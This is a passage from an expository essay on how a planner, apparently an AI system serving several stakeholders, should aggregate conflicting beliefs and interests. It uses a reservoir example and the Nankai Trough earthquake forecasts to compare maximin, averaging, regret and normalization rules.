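| All possible weights | **HOLD 52**, LOWER 40, SHARE 50 | HOLD 38, LOWER 40, **SHARE 50** |

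Caution about beliefs alone changes the choice from HOLD to LOWER. Priority for the worse-off group alone doesn't change it, because at a 0.4 chance of a wet season the risk of flooding is worth taking even for the town. SHARE wins when the planner has both. It would also win with full priority and no caution if the planner simply adopted the town's forecast of 0.6, since HOLD would then be worth 38. (Strictly, the theorems require every weight to be positive, so the bottom row is a limiting case.)

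Whether the planner can be cautious about beliefs or averse to inequality depends partly on when the planner must follow unanimous agreement. Under the full Pareto principle, the before-the-event formula must use each person's own belief, which rules out caution about beliefs but allows any degree of aversion to inequality. The after-the-event formula allows neither. Hayashi and Lombardi therefore require the planner to follow agreement only when everyone gains according to every member's belief. The planner can then be both cautious about beliefs and averse to inequality, with beliefs that stay inside the convex hull of the members' beliefs.

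### Before or after the event

The two formulas can give different results even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities*, retell an example from Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997). Two people face two equally likely states, and a planner has three policies. Each pair below lists what the first and second person get. The last two columns show the results of applying maximin over people, one to expected utilities and the other to the outcome in each state.

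| Policy | First state | Second state | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| P3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Before the event, P1 and P2 look equally good because each person has an even chance of getting 1 under both. After the event, P2 looks no better than P3 because one person always ends up with nothing under either. But P2 seems fairer than P3 because it gives the second person a chance, and P1 seems more equal than P2 because the two people always end up with the same amount. Neither order of evaluation captures both of these judgments.

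Ben-Porath and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the two evaluations. An equal mix of the last two columns gives 0.5 for P1, 0.25 for P2 and 0 for P3, which matches both judgments. Gajdos and Maurin derive a broader family of rules from axioms. When the two orders give different values, these rules must give a value strictly between them.

The order of evaluation also determines whether the system approves the side contract between the town and the farmers. Maximin over people favours the contract before the event, but after the event the contract is worth only 30 under any belief about the weather, compared with 50 for SHARE. Evaluating each season first therefore keeps the system from approving a bet just because both groups expect to win it.

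Caution about beliefs can also work against equality in this example. Suppose the chance of the second state could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the planner gives each person a fixed weight of one half. P1 is then worth 0.3, because under the least favorable belief the good state has only a 0.3 chance. P3 is worth 0.5 under every belief. A planner who is cautious about beliefs and neutral about inequality therefore prefers P3, which gives one person everything and the other nothing. Hayashi and Lombardi suggest this may be reasonable if 1 means surviving a disaster and 0 means dying in it, because P3 guarantees a survivor, while everyone could die under P1.

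### One function for states and for people

A recent theorem supports the step from caution to priority more strongly than the veil does. In *Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty*, Gonzalez and Huynh (2026) study a planner who uses a function F to combine each person's utilities across states into a single number, then uses a separate rule to choose an act based on those numbers. Their Aggregation Consistency axiom requires that if the rule selects the same acts in every state, it must also select those acts after F has combined the states.

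The choice between LOWER and SHARE illustrates the proof. LOWER gives the town 80 and the farmers 40, while SHARE gives both 50. Imagine a second state in which the town and the farmers swap places, so that LOWER gives the town 40 and the farmers 80. An anonymous rule makes the same choice in both states, so by Aggregation Consistency it must also make that choice in the combined problem. If F takes the lowest utility across the two states, each group gets 40 from LOWER and 50 from SHARE. Everyone then prefers SHARE, so the rule must select it in the combined problem and therefore in the original one. If F takes the average, each group gets 60 from LOWER and 50 from SHARE, so the rule must select LOWER in both problems.

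So the way the planner combines states determines the way it combines people. With some further conditions on F, Gonzalez and Huynh derive two families of rules. The first is the generalized averages, which include the ordinary average behind utilitarianism and versions that give extra weight to low values. The second consists of the maximum and the minimum, which gives maximin when applied to people.

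The result requires F to be the same for everyone, which doesn't fit stakeholders with conflicting beliefs. The minimum is also more extreme than maxmin expected utility, because it uses an option's utility in the worst state rather than its expected utility under the worst probability. For the town, HOLD would be worth 10, its utility in a wet season, instead of 38.

The axiom is also stronger than its motivation justifies. Gonzalez and Huynh want to prevent a planner from rejecting an act that it would choose in every state. A planner that adds up people's utilities and then applies maximin over beliefs already avoids this. If an act has the highest total utility in both seasons, it has the highest expected total under every belief, so it also has the highest minimum expected total. The theorem doesn't push this planner towards the worst off, because the theorem's planner first reduces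 each person's prospects to one number. Someone who doesn't accept that order of steps can be cautious about beliefs and consistent in the intended sense without giving priority to the worst off.

### When equal protection makes the total less certain

Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, find that caution and equality can conflict. In their opening example, an earthquake threatens three buildings and a planner has two units of protection to divide among them. A building's chance of surviving equals the share of a unit it receives. The allocation (1, 1, 0) saves two buildings for certain and leaves the third unprotected, while (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) gives every building the same two-thirds chance.

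Exactly one building collapses under (1, 1, 0). Under equal protection, the expected number of collapses is also one, but the actual number depends on how the collapses are related.

| How the collapses are related | Collapses under (1, 1, 0) | Collapses under (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| One collapse rules out the others | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 to 3, with a 1/27 chance of 3 |
| All or none | 1 | 3 with a chance of 1/3, otherwise 0 |

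A planner who doesn't know which row is right faces no ambiguity about the total under (1, 1, 0) and a lot under equal protection. Blanchet and colleagues prove that in this model, for a fixed amount of protection, more equality is equivalent to more ambiguity about the total loss. Maximin over people still selects equal protection, which raises the lowest chance of survival from 0 to 2/3.

How strongly caution favors unequal protection depends on how bad it is to lose several buildings at once. Suppose the damage is the square of the number of collapses, so that three together do nine times as much damage as one. The expected damage is 1 under (1, 1, 0), but it could be as high as 9 × 1/3 = 3 under equal protection, so a planner who minimizes the worst expected damage abandons the third building. If the damage instead equals the number of collapses, the expected damage is 1 in every row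 and the two allocations tie.

The ambiguity in this model is about how losses are correlated, and it can remain even if the town and the farmers agree on every building's chance of collapse. Maximin over beliefs adds up utilities, so it would rank the two allocations equally if the disagreement were only about the correlation. It ranks P3 above P1 because P1's expected total depends on which belief is right, not because of how losses are correlated.

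## What anonymity and equal weights mean for real stakeholders

So far, we have treated the town and the farmers as two parties of equal standing with utilities on a single scale. This makes four assumptions, and a planner can accept some without the others.

Anonymity of people means the ranking of acts does not change when people swap both their utilities and their beliefs. Anonymity of beliefs means only the set of beliefs matters, not who holds each one. Equal weights mean a point of utility counts the same whoever receives it. A common utility scale means a point stands for the same amount of welfare for everyone.

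| Assumption | Maximin over beliefs | Maximin over people, leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity of people | Holds only if weights are equal | Always holds |
| Anonymity of beliefs | Always holds | Fails if each person's own belief determines their expected utility |
| Equal weights | Optional | No weights to choose |
| Common scale | Needed for gains and losses | Needed for levels of welfare |

The last row matters in practice. If we add 20 points to each of the farmers' utilities, the total for every act rises by 20, so maximin over beliefs still selects LOWER. But the lowest expected utility of any group is now 38 for HOLD, 60 for LOWER and 50 for SHARE, so maximin over people switches from SHARE to LOWER. Of the two rules, only maximin over people depends on where each group's zero is set.

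Equal weights mean little until someone fixes the scale of each person's utilities, because rescaling those utilities has the same effect as changing the person's weight. Neither Alon and Gayer's theorem nor Li's requires equal weights.

The planner in Brandl's *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) maximizes expected utility with a single belief, so it isn't cautious in the way Alon and Gayer's planner is. Its belief is a weighted average of people's beliefs, and its utility is a weighted sum of their normalized utilities. Without anonymity, Brandl's axioms give each person a positive weight for their belief and another for their utility, and the two can differ. Adding anonymity makes all the weights equal. A rule that counts one person double satisfies every other axiom, so the equal weights depend on assuming anonymity.

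### Swapping beliefs

Suppose the town and the farmers keep their utilities but swap beliefs, so that the town gives a wet season a probability of 0.2 and the farmers give it 0.6. The town's expected utility from HOLD is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 80 = 66, and the farmers' is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 90 = 72.

| Act | Maximin over people, before the swap | Maximin over people, after the swap | Maximin over beliefs, before and after |
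|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 38 | **66** | 110 |
| LOWER | 40 | 40 | **120** |
| SHARE | **50** | 50 | 100 |

Maximin over people now selects HOLD instead of SHARE. Maximin over beliefs still selects LOWER, because the set of beliefs is the same and the rule applies each belief to everyone's utilities.

Li draws a similar contrast between his planner and Alon and Gayer's. Their axioms always combine a person's utilities with that person's own belief, so he says their planner has to identify who holds each belief. His planner puts all the beliefs into one set and ignores who contributed them.

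But swapping beliefs doesn't change what Alon and Gayer's axioms require, because none of the three applies where people disagree about both probabilities and wants. Who holds which belief does make a practical difference under maximin over people and under the full Pareto principle. After the swap, for example, both groups prefer HOLD to SHARE, so the Pareto principle rules out SHARE.

Tracking owners has some merit because it lets people judge their own prospects. If the town knows its river well and considers a flood unlikely, the system has some reason to accept the town's view of a risk that the town will bear. But the town loses its protection only because it is confident. It still gets 10 from HOLD if the season is wet. If its confidence comes from an outdated flood map, maximin over people exposes it to flooding because it is misinformed.

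A planner can protect the worst-off group without tracking which group holds which belief. Under Hayashi and Lombardi's before-the-event formula, it can score each group using the belief in the whole set that is least favourable to that group. For HOLD, that gives the town 38 and the farmers 72. The scores are then 38, 40 and 50, and SHARE wins both before and after the swap.

### One outlier against everyone else

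As with the bet on the grant, the number of people who hold a belief doesn't affect the choice of act. If everyone gives a wet season a probability of 0.2, HOLD is worth 150 and wins. If one person gives it 0.51 instead, HOLD is worth 119 and LOWER wins, whether ten or ten million others still give it 0.2.

The influence runs in only one direction, since one person at 0.2 among others at 0.6 can't bring HOLD back.

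Maximin over beliefs has mixed results when a minority is well informed. Suppose a hydrologist measures deep snow in the mountains and gives a wet season a probability of 0.6, while everyone else gives it 0.2 because the last three seasons were dry. Maximin protects the town, whereas a majority vote on the forecast would have left it exposed. But if the hydrologist finds almost no snow and everyone else expects a wet season, the system ignores the best evidence available, and the farmers go short of water unnecessarily.

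A crank who is certain of a wet season because of a dream has the same power as the hydrologist, and reduces HOLD's value to 70. (Someone who simply wants LOWER could also claim to expect rain, which is a separate problem.)

The problem gets worse as the number of people grows, since a large population is more likely to contain someone with an extreme belief. If one person is certain of a wet season and another is certain of a dry one, the convex hull contains every probability from 0 to 1. The system then values each act at its total in its worst season (70 for HOLD, 120 for LOWER and 100 for SHARE), whatever anyone else forecasts. With millions of stakeholders and no screening of beliefs, maximin over beliefs could easily make no use of probabilities at all.

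### Who decides which beliefs count

One remedy is to screen the beliefs first. Li's criterion allows this because it works with any set of reasonable beliefs, but social ambiguity avoidance rules it out. Li suggests that experts advising the government could supply the beliefs that don't contradict hard evidence, or that the planner could use everyone's beliefs. If each person has a range of beliefs, the planner could use only the beliefs that all the ranges share, or every belief in any of them.

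Whoever chooses between two methods of combining the stakeholders' beliefs can in effect choose the act, even if both methods take everyone's opinion into account. Suppose the town considers any probability of a wet season from 0.4 to 0.7 reasonable, and the farmers consider any from 0.1 to 0.45 reasonable. If the system uses only the probabilities both groups accept, from 0.4 to 0.45, HOLD is worth at least 125 and wins. If it uses all the probabilities either group accepts, from 0.1 to 0.7, HOLD could be worth as little as 100, and LOWER wins.

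Any screening test should be based on how people reached their beliefs. A test that removed beliefs far from the majority view would exclude the hydrologist's as well as the crank's.

### Two forecasts for one earthquake

Japan's government has had to deal with conflicting probabilities of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake in the Nankai Trough, an undersea zone off the Pacific coast. Until September 2025, the official chance of one within 30 years was about 80%. The government's Earthquake Research Committee then replaced this figure with two ranges, 60% to 90% or more and 20% to 50%. According to *Nankai Trough megaquake* (JST, 2025), the committee had never listed two probabilities side by side before.

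The higher range comes from a method that uses records of how much the ground at Murotsu port rose in past earthquakes, where a larger uplift goes with a longer wait until the next earthquake. The lower range comes from a model that uses only the timing of past earthquakes. Most earthquakes at ocean trenches get the estimate based only on timing, and only the Nankai Trough gets the one that uses uplift (Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, 2025).

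*Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* (The Asia Business Daily) reports that some critics doubt the higher range, saying that the historical records are ambiguous and that construction work may have changed the ground level at the port. *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (Adnkronos, 2025) reports that the committee itself widened the range partly because the uplift data were unreliable.

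The Earthquake Research Committee concluded that there was no scientific way to tell which of the two methods was better. It advised officials to tell residents mainly that the risk is in the highest of three categories, which is true of both ranges. Where officials need to give a number, it recommended stressing the higher range, on the principle "when in doubt, act".

According to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, the lower estimate had already appeared in the 2013 assessment, which put it at 10% to 30% in the explanatory notes and gave the higher estimate, then 60% to 70%, in the main text. Officials updated only the higher one each year. They hadn't judged its method scientifically better in 2013 either, but had kept it because the previous edition used it. So for twelve years, a decision about presentation largely determined which estimate the public heard.

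Publishing both ranges also had a drawback. The mayor of Shizuoka told reporters that the gap between them was "extremely confusing", according to Tokyo Weekender, and the mayor of Tokoname was also concerned about the wider spread of figures. News reports can also still leave out the lower range. The summary line of *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (South China Morning Post, 2026) gives only the 60% to 90% range.

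The committee's advice is close to maximin over beliefs. An earthquake does harm however well the government has prepared, so the higher probability of an earthquake is the less favourable belief for almost any policy, and officials can use it throughout. But in the reservoir case, the least favourable belief depends on which act is being evaluated.

The case also shows how the choice of beliefs can affect third parties. In a hypothetical example, a government can protect either the Nankai coast or another region, where the only official estimate of the probability of an earthquake is 55%. An earthquake causes a loss of 100 in an unprotected region and no loss in a protected one. The expected loss is 55 if the government protects the Nankai coast, and between 20 and 90 if it protects the other region, depending on the belief about the Nankai Trough. Under maximin over beliefs, the government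 compares the worst-case expected losses, 55 and 90, and protects the Nankai coast.

With only the lower range, the expected loss from protecting the other region would be at most 50, and the planner would protect that region. The Nankai coast comes first because scientists have used a second method there. If a second method put the other region's chance at 95%, the order would reverse. A planner who is cautious about disputed probabilities can therefore favour whichever place has been studied with more models. To be fair to both regions, the planner would have to use the same standard in each to decide which beliefs to count, and that may require more research.

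### Weights and the size of groups

Maximin over beliefs also needs weights on utilities. Doubling the farmers' weight changes its choice from LOWER to HOLD, and any weight above about 1.31 times the town's is enough to do so.

One natural way to set weights is to count people. Suppose each group's utilities in the reservoir table apply to every member of that group. The table below compares equal weight per group with equal weight per person for two populations. The weights are scaled so that the smaller group has a weight of 1, which keeps the numbers small.

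| Weights | Town's weight | Farmers' weight | HOLD | LOWER | SHARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per group | 1 | 1 | 110 | **120** | 100 |
| One per person, nine residents for every farmer | 9 | 1 | 414 | **760** | 500 |
| One per person, four farmers for every resident | 1 | 4 | **326** | 240 | 250 |

Equal weights can be given to groups or to individuals, and either can be defended as equal treatment. If the town and the farmers each get one weight, they have an equal say as communities, but where residents outnumber farmers nine to one, each farmer counts nine times as much as a resident. Giving each person one weight avoids this, but a small group can then lose every time its interests conflict with a large one's.

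One weight per group also makes the result depend on how people organize. If the farmers register as two groups, upstream and downstream, their combined weight doubles and the system switches from LOWER to HOLD, although nobody's utilities or beliefs have changed. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, rule this out with an axiom: splitting a group into two parts with the same prospects must leave social welfare unchanged. They study income distributions among groups of people with different opportunities, such as people with rich parents and people with poor parents. Their rule weights each group by its share of the population but can still give priority to groups that do badly:

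V = −(1/θ) × ln[Σ q(s) × e^(−θU(s))],

where q(s) is group s's share of the population, U(s) is its expected utility, and θ is a positive number that measures how much the planner dislikes unequal opportunities. When θ is close to zero, V is close to average utility. As θ grows, V approaches the lowest expected utility of any group, as in maximin over people.

We can apply this formula to the reservoir, using each group's own belief. If the groups are the same size, SHARE is the best act when θ is above about 0.06. If the farmers are only a tenth of the population, θ has to be above about 0.23. A small group can therefore still get priority, but only if the planner cares more about inequality.

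Maximin over people ignores group size. Splitting the farmers into two groups with identical prospects wouldn't change the result, but splitting them into groups with different prospects can. Suppose that under SHARE, the tenth of the farmers who live at the far end of the pipe get 5 each and the rest get 55. The farmers' average is still 50, so SHARE wins if they count as one group. If the farmers at the end of the pipe count separately, SHARE scores 5 and LOWER wins with 40. A system that applies maximin to groups protects the worst-off group on its list, but that group may not include the people who are worst off.

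Whatever the weights are, there is a good case for setting them before anyone knows which act they favour. Brandl argues that a theory is incomplete if its user can choose new weights for every decision. In the reservoir case, someone who had already seen the table could get either HOLD or LOWER by choosing the farmers' weight.

### What normalization does to people's stakes

The weights depend on a common utility scale, and it isn't obvious where one would come from. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility (2026)* notes that earlier work on social choice often assumes people's utilities are comparable without establishing when this is justified. It looks for cases where people's preferences share enough structure to provide a scale, but an AI system can't assume that its stakeholders' preferences do.

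The usual fallback is 0–1 normalization. Among the outcomes in the reservoir table, the town's utilities run from 10 to 80 and the farmers' from 40 to 90. So we subtract 10 from the town's expected utilities and divide by 70, and subtract 40 from the farmers' and divide by 50.

| Act | Town | Farmers | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 0.40 | 0.88 | **0.40** |
| LOWER | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
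| SHARE | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Maximin over people now selects HOLD instead of SHARE. LOWER's score drops to zero because it gives the farmers their worst available outcome, even though on the original scale they are much better off under LOWER than the town is in a flood.

Maximin over beliefs also switches to HOLD. With equal weights on the normalized utilities, HOLD is worth 1.04, LOWER 1.00 and SHARE 0.77. Dividing the farmers' utilities by 50 and the town's by 70 makes each of the farmers' points count 1.4 times as much as each of the town's, just above the 1.31 needed to favour HOLD.

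*Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities (2020)* points out that normalization is itself a way of comparing people. Normalization treats the distance from each person's worst outcome to their best as equally important. Kurata and Nakamura defend this as a comparison of satisfaction, because each number reflects how close someone is to the best outcome they could have had.

That is a reasonable measure if everyone has roughly the same amount to gain or lose. But suppose a rowing club gets 72 from HOLD, 71 from SHARE and 70 from LOWER. After normalization, these become 1, 0.5 and 0. Two points for the club now count as much as 70 points for the town, and LOWER would score zero under maximin over people even if it were ideal for everyone else.

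Normalization magnifies small stakes and shrinks large ones. For a household that could drown, utilities might run from −500 to 80. A ten-point loss then lowers the household's normalized utility by less than 0.02, even though the loss is as large as any other resident's ten-point loss.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities (2019)* explains that normalizing utilities prevents people from overshadowing others by reporting enormous ones. The paper also admits that researchers normalize partly because it helps them prove good performance guarantees for their algorithms. An AI system that can't verify what people tell it has a practical reason to limit the influence of extreme reports, but the same limit applies to someone who really might drown.

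Normalized scores also depend on which options are on the list. *Quantifying Inefficiency (2024)* traces this complaint to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. Suppose someone adds a fourth act, DRAIN, which gives the town 45 and the farmers 0 in either season. Both groups prefer SHARE to DRAIN, so nobody would choose DRAIN. But the farmers' scale now runs from 0 to 90, which raises their normalized utility to 0.44 for LOWER and 0.56 for SHARE. These are now the lowest scores for those two acts, and the lowest for HOLD is 0.40. Adding DRAIN therefore moves SHARE from second place to first and HOLD from first to third.

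The ranking changes because DRAIN is the farmers' new worst outcome. Kurata and Nakamura consider some such changes reasonable, since a new extreme can make an old outcome look like a compromise. But if an AI system generates its own options, its choice may depend on how many bad ideas it happened to list.

A planner can avoid this by fixing the scale at reference points that do not depend on the options. Quantifying Inefficiency mentions work by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber that scales utilities so that a little extra consumption is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. A reservoir system could set 0 at losing one's home and 1 at having a secure home and enough water. People would have to agree on those reference points, but they could do that before seeing the options.

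### Reasons to treat stakeholders unequally

Real stakeholders differ in ways that may justify treating them unequally, but anonymity of people prevents a rule from considering some of these differences. Wienand and colleagues acknowledge that their version of anonymity excludes some plausible egalitarian views, such as preferring a society in which rich and poor families change places from one generation to the next. At the reservoir, the town may have accepted flooding three times in the past decade for the farmers' benefit. An anonymous rule can take this history into account only if the past flooding already affects the town's current utilities.

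Expertise is a reason to give people's beliefs unequal weight, but not their interests. A hydrologist's forecast deserves more weight than a crank's, but an hour without water is no worse for the hydrologist. Brandl's separate weights allow for this, since a person's belief can have a large weight while their utility has an ordinary one. Maximin over beliefs doesn't weight beliefs, so it can account for expertise only by excluding some of them.

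Legal authority, by contrast, can rule out options. For example, water law may guarantee the farmers a minimum supply that LOWER would not provide. Without LOWER, maximin over beliefs selects HOLD, with 110 against SHARE's 100, while maximin over people still selects SHARE. The law may also determine who can set the weights or overrule the system, and current AI agents often have rules about whose instructions take priority. But the power to decide isn't evidence about the weather, so it isn't a reason to prefer the official's forecast.

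A right also differs from a large weight. If we multiply the town's weight by ten to protect it from flooding, the system still selects HOLD once the farmers' weight is above about 13. A right could instead exclude any act that makes a flood too likely, but the stakeholders disagree about how likely a flood is. If the town has a right not to face more than a 50% chance of flooding, HOLD violates that right under the town's forecast but not under the farmers'. The rule has to specify whose forecast applies, and it seems hard to justify using the more optimistic one when someone else bears the risk.

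Whether people who are more exposed to harm should get extra weight depends partly on how utilities are scaled. On a common scale, their utilities already reflect the harm, so extra weight would count it twice unless the planner also wants to give priority to people who are badly off. 0–1 normalization removes information about the size of the harm, so extra weight may be needed to account for it.

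Some of the people affected by a decision are never consulted. Suppose they include a village downstream that gets 0 from HOLD in a wet season and 60 in a dry one, and 60 from the other two acts in either season. Without the village, maximin over people selects HOLD, with a score of 66, when the town and the farmers have swapped beliefs. But the expected value of HOLD to the village is only 48 if the probability of a wet season is 0.2, and 24 if it is 0.6, so including the village makes SHARE the winner under either forecast.

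The system can estimate an absent group's utilities more easily than its beliefs. It could at least ask the village for a forecast, but future residents have none. Maximin over people, in the form that uses each person's own belief, can't evaluate future residents' prospects until the planner chooses a belief for them. Maximin over beliefs doesn't need this step, because it already applies other people's beliefs to everyone's utilities.

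## Pooling, learning and other ways to handle conflicting beliefs

Maximin over beliefs is one way to choose when forecasts conflict, but most alternatives select a different act in the reservoir case. If the two groups have equal weight and the probability of a wet season is p, HOLD has an expected total of 170 − 100p, which exceeds LOWER's 120 only if p is below one half. SHARE has a lower total than LOWER whatever the forecast, so each rule below selects either HOLD or LOWER.

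### Averaging the beliefs

The simplest alternative is to average the two forecasts. The average is a probability of 0.4, at which HOLD is worth 130, LOWER 120 and SHARE 100, so HOLD is best. If the town's forecast has weight w and the farmers' has weight 1 − w, HOLD is worth 150 − 40w, and LOWER is best only if w is more than 0.75.

The main argument for averaging comes from Gilboa and colleagues. If society is indifferent between two acts whenever everyone agrees on the odds and is indifferent between them, then society's belief must be a weighted combination of individual beliefs.

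The proof begins with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of one half. Suppose each person thinks events E and F equally likely, but society thinks F more likely. With infinitely many states, there is a third event whose probability, for each person and for society, is halfway between the probability of E and the probability that F does not happen. Each person gives this third event a probability of one half, but society gives it less, which the first step rules out. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on the probabilities individuals give it, and a similar argument shows the dependence is linear.

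The theorem requires only that the weights on beliefs add up to 1, so without further conditions some could be negative. Brandl gets equal weights from axioms that also cover changes in people's preferences. The most distinctive axiom applies when society is indifferent between two acts and one person doesn't care which of them society chooses. If that person comes to prefer the first act, society must prefer it too, provided that the person's new belief and society's old one give the same odds for both acts. Brandl's rule also normalizes utilities to a 0–1 scale. In the reservoir case, it gives HOLD 1.36, LOWER 1.00 and SHARE 0.77. His proof needs at least three people, so it could cover residents and farmers as individuals but not the town and the farmers as two parties. He leaves the two-person case open.

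Averaging people's updated beliefs generally gives a different answer from updating their average belief, as Pivato and Tchouante point out. This is a problem because the order can change the decision even when people agree about what the evidence means. Suppose a river gauge gives a reading that both groups consider 1.6 times as likely before a wet season as before a dry one. The town's probability of a wet season rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and the farmers' from 0.20 to 0.29. The new average is 0.496, so HOLD is worth 120.4 and the system chooses it. If the system instead averages before updating, its probability rises from 0.400 to 0.516, HOLD is worth 118.4 and the system chooses LOWER.

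Pivato and Tchouante note that a 2021 result by Dietrich avoids this by using a geometric average. With two people, the system multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives a 0.38 chance of a wet season before the reading and 0.495 after it, whether the system averages or updates first.

A geometric average also solves the earlier problem of the three pumps. Each engineer has ruled out one of the outer pumps, so both outer pumps get a probability of zero and the middle pump gets 1. But if one person is certain of a dry season, the group's probability of a wet season also falls to zero, however many others disagree. An ordinary average is much less sensitive to a single outlier.

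### Regret and the best case

Minimax regret compares each act with the best act available under the same belief. The shortfall is the act's regret, and the planner chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| Act | Expected total, town's belief | Expected total, farmers' belief | Regret, town's belief | Regret, farmers' belief | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 110 | 150 | 10 | 0 | **10** |
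| LOWER | 120 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| SHARE | 100 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The planner chooses HOLD because its maximum regret is smaller. HOLD is 10 points worse than LOWER if the town is right, but LOWER is 30 points worse than HOLD if the farmers are right. Beliefs between the two forecasts never produce a larger regret, so the planner only has to check those two forecasts.

Unlike maximin over beliefs, minimax regret lets a single forecast change the choice in either direction. When everyone else gives a wet season a probability of 0.6, a single forecast of 0.2 is enough to switch the planner back to HOLD. When everyone else says 0.2, a single forecast switches the planner to LOWER only if it is above 0.8.

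The drawback, as with 0–1 normalization, is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the system could also SELL most of the water to a neighbouring district, for a total of 200 if the season is wet and the reservoir refills, and 60 if it is dry. SELL is worth 144 under the town's belief and 88 under the farmers'. The largest regret is now 34 for HOLD, 30 for LOWER, 50 for SHARE and 62 for SELL. LOWER now wins instead of HOLD, although SELL comes last. Adding SELL would not change the choice under maximin over beliefs or under averaging.

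Leonid Hurwicz's 1951 rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, also selects HOLD unless the worst case gets more than 0.75 of the weight. With equal weights, HOLD is worth 130, the same as under the average belief.

In a larger group, the half-and-half mixture no longer matches the average belief, because the mixture depends only on the most extreme beliefs. If 999 people give a wet season a probability of 0.6 and one person gives it 0.2, HOLD is worth about 110 under the average belief, and LOWER is the better choice. Under the mixture, HOLD is still worth 130. Someone also has to choose how much weight to put on the worst case, a choice Pivato and Tchouante would treat as a matter of prudence, not of evidence or ethics.

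### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Maximin and the Hurwicz mixture ignore how plausible each belief is. Smooth ambiguity aversion, a model that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, takes this into account. As Pivato and Tchouante explain, the planner assigns a probability μ(p) to each belief p being the right one. The value of an act is then

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(EUₚ(f)), with the sum running over the beliefs,

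where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the planner simply averages the beliefs. If φ flattens out as expected utility rises, a drop in expected utility under one belief outweighs an equal rise under another, which makes the planner averse to ambiguity.

Suppose the two forecasts are equally likely to be right and φ(x) = −e^(−x/k), where a smaller k means more caution. When k is 50, HOLD is worth the same as a certain total of about 126, which makes it better than LOWER. When k is 10, HOLD is worth only about 117, so LOWER is better. The preferred option changes when k is about 16. As k rises, the value of HOLD approaches 130, its value under averaging, and as k falls, it approaches 110, its value under maximin.

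Mudekereza notes that Stanca derived a rule of this type in 2021 for a society whose members each have a single belief. The rule's advantage over maximin is that the planner can give a crank's forecast a tiny weight instead of excluding it. But the planner must say how likely each forecaster is to be right, and stakeholders who disagree about the season may disagree about that too.

### Leaving HOLD and LOWER unranked

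A planner can also stop after the first step of Danan and colleagues' model, which counts only comparisons that hold under every admitted belief and so leaves HOLD and LOWER unranked. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed a similar standard in 2014, using all the beliefs in the convex hull. According to Mudekereza, they worried that psychological biases were distorting people's forecasts, which would leave the planner no reason to trust one forecast over another.

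With only a few acts, the system can compare each pair under the two forecasts. For larger problems, Danan and colleagues also describe a shortcut, which is to find the act with the highest expected total under each belief in turn. If the system can blend acts freely, every act that survives the pairwise comparisons is best under some belief. Without blending, the shortcut can miss some of the surviving acts. Suppose the system could open an old sluice gate, for a total of 100 if the season is wet and 130 if it is dry. This act beats HOLD under the town's belief and LOWER under the farmers', but it isn't the best act under any belief. If blending were possible, half of HOLD and half of LOWER, with totals of 95 and 145, would beat the sluice gate under both forecasts.

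An incomplete ranking is useful because it shows which disagreements matter. The groups only need to find out whether the probability is above or below one half, not its exact value, and they might look for evidence on that point or ask an official to decide. But the rainy season will come whether or not they have settled the question. If the reservoir is already full, withholding judgment for too long has the same effect as choosing HOLD.

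### When every forecast might be wrong

The true probability may also lie outside the range that people believe. Mudekereza's planner therefore values an act by

V(f) = min over p of [EUₚ(f) + λ × D(p, Q)],

where Q is the set of beliefs the planner considers plausible and D(p, Q) measures how far p is from the nearest one. A smaller λ makes the penalty on beliefs outside Q lighter and the planner more fearful.

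Suppose λ is 50 and Q is the whole hull, from 0.2 to 0.6. HOLD is then worth about 91, less than its 110 under maximin, because the planner also fears that a wet season is even more likely than the town believes. LOWER is still worth 120, so the planner chooses it. Mudekereza proves that replacing the whole hull with the two forecasts would make no difference.

He shows that this planner ends up with one person's belief, assuming that the planner chooses Q from within the hull to maximize social welfare under the best available act. Adding a belief to Q can only lower an act's value, so the planner keeps just one. In the reservoir example, with λ still at 50, the planner picks the farmers' belief, under which HOLD is worth about 129.

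So a planner who fears that every forecast is wrong ends up using the most favourable one. Mudekereza's example shows that the same selection step would lead a planner using ordinary maxmin expected utility to keep only one belief. The result therefore gives little reason to abandon the full set of forecasts, unless choosing the set in this way can be justified.

The planner can end up averaging beliefs again if each person has a range of acceptable beliefs and the planner may use only those that everyone accepts. Suppose the town and the farmers each accept any belief within the same distance of their own forecast, and that distance is just large enough for the two ranges to meet. The planner then has to use the meeting point, which in Mudekereza's model is a weighted average of the forecasts. With the measure of distance he uses most, this average is a 0.39 chance of a wet season. If the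 ranges were any narrower, they would not meet, and the planner would have to follow one group alone.

### Learning who is right

A system that runs the reservoir for years will see how accurate each group's forecasts are. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study an agent that makes a series of decisions on behalf of several people, its principals. The principals have different beliefs and agree on a policy before the agent starts. The policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's, where each principal's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs.

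Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent with two principals must choose each action to maximize

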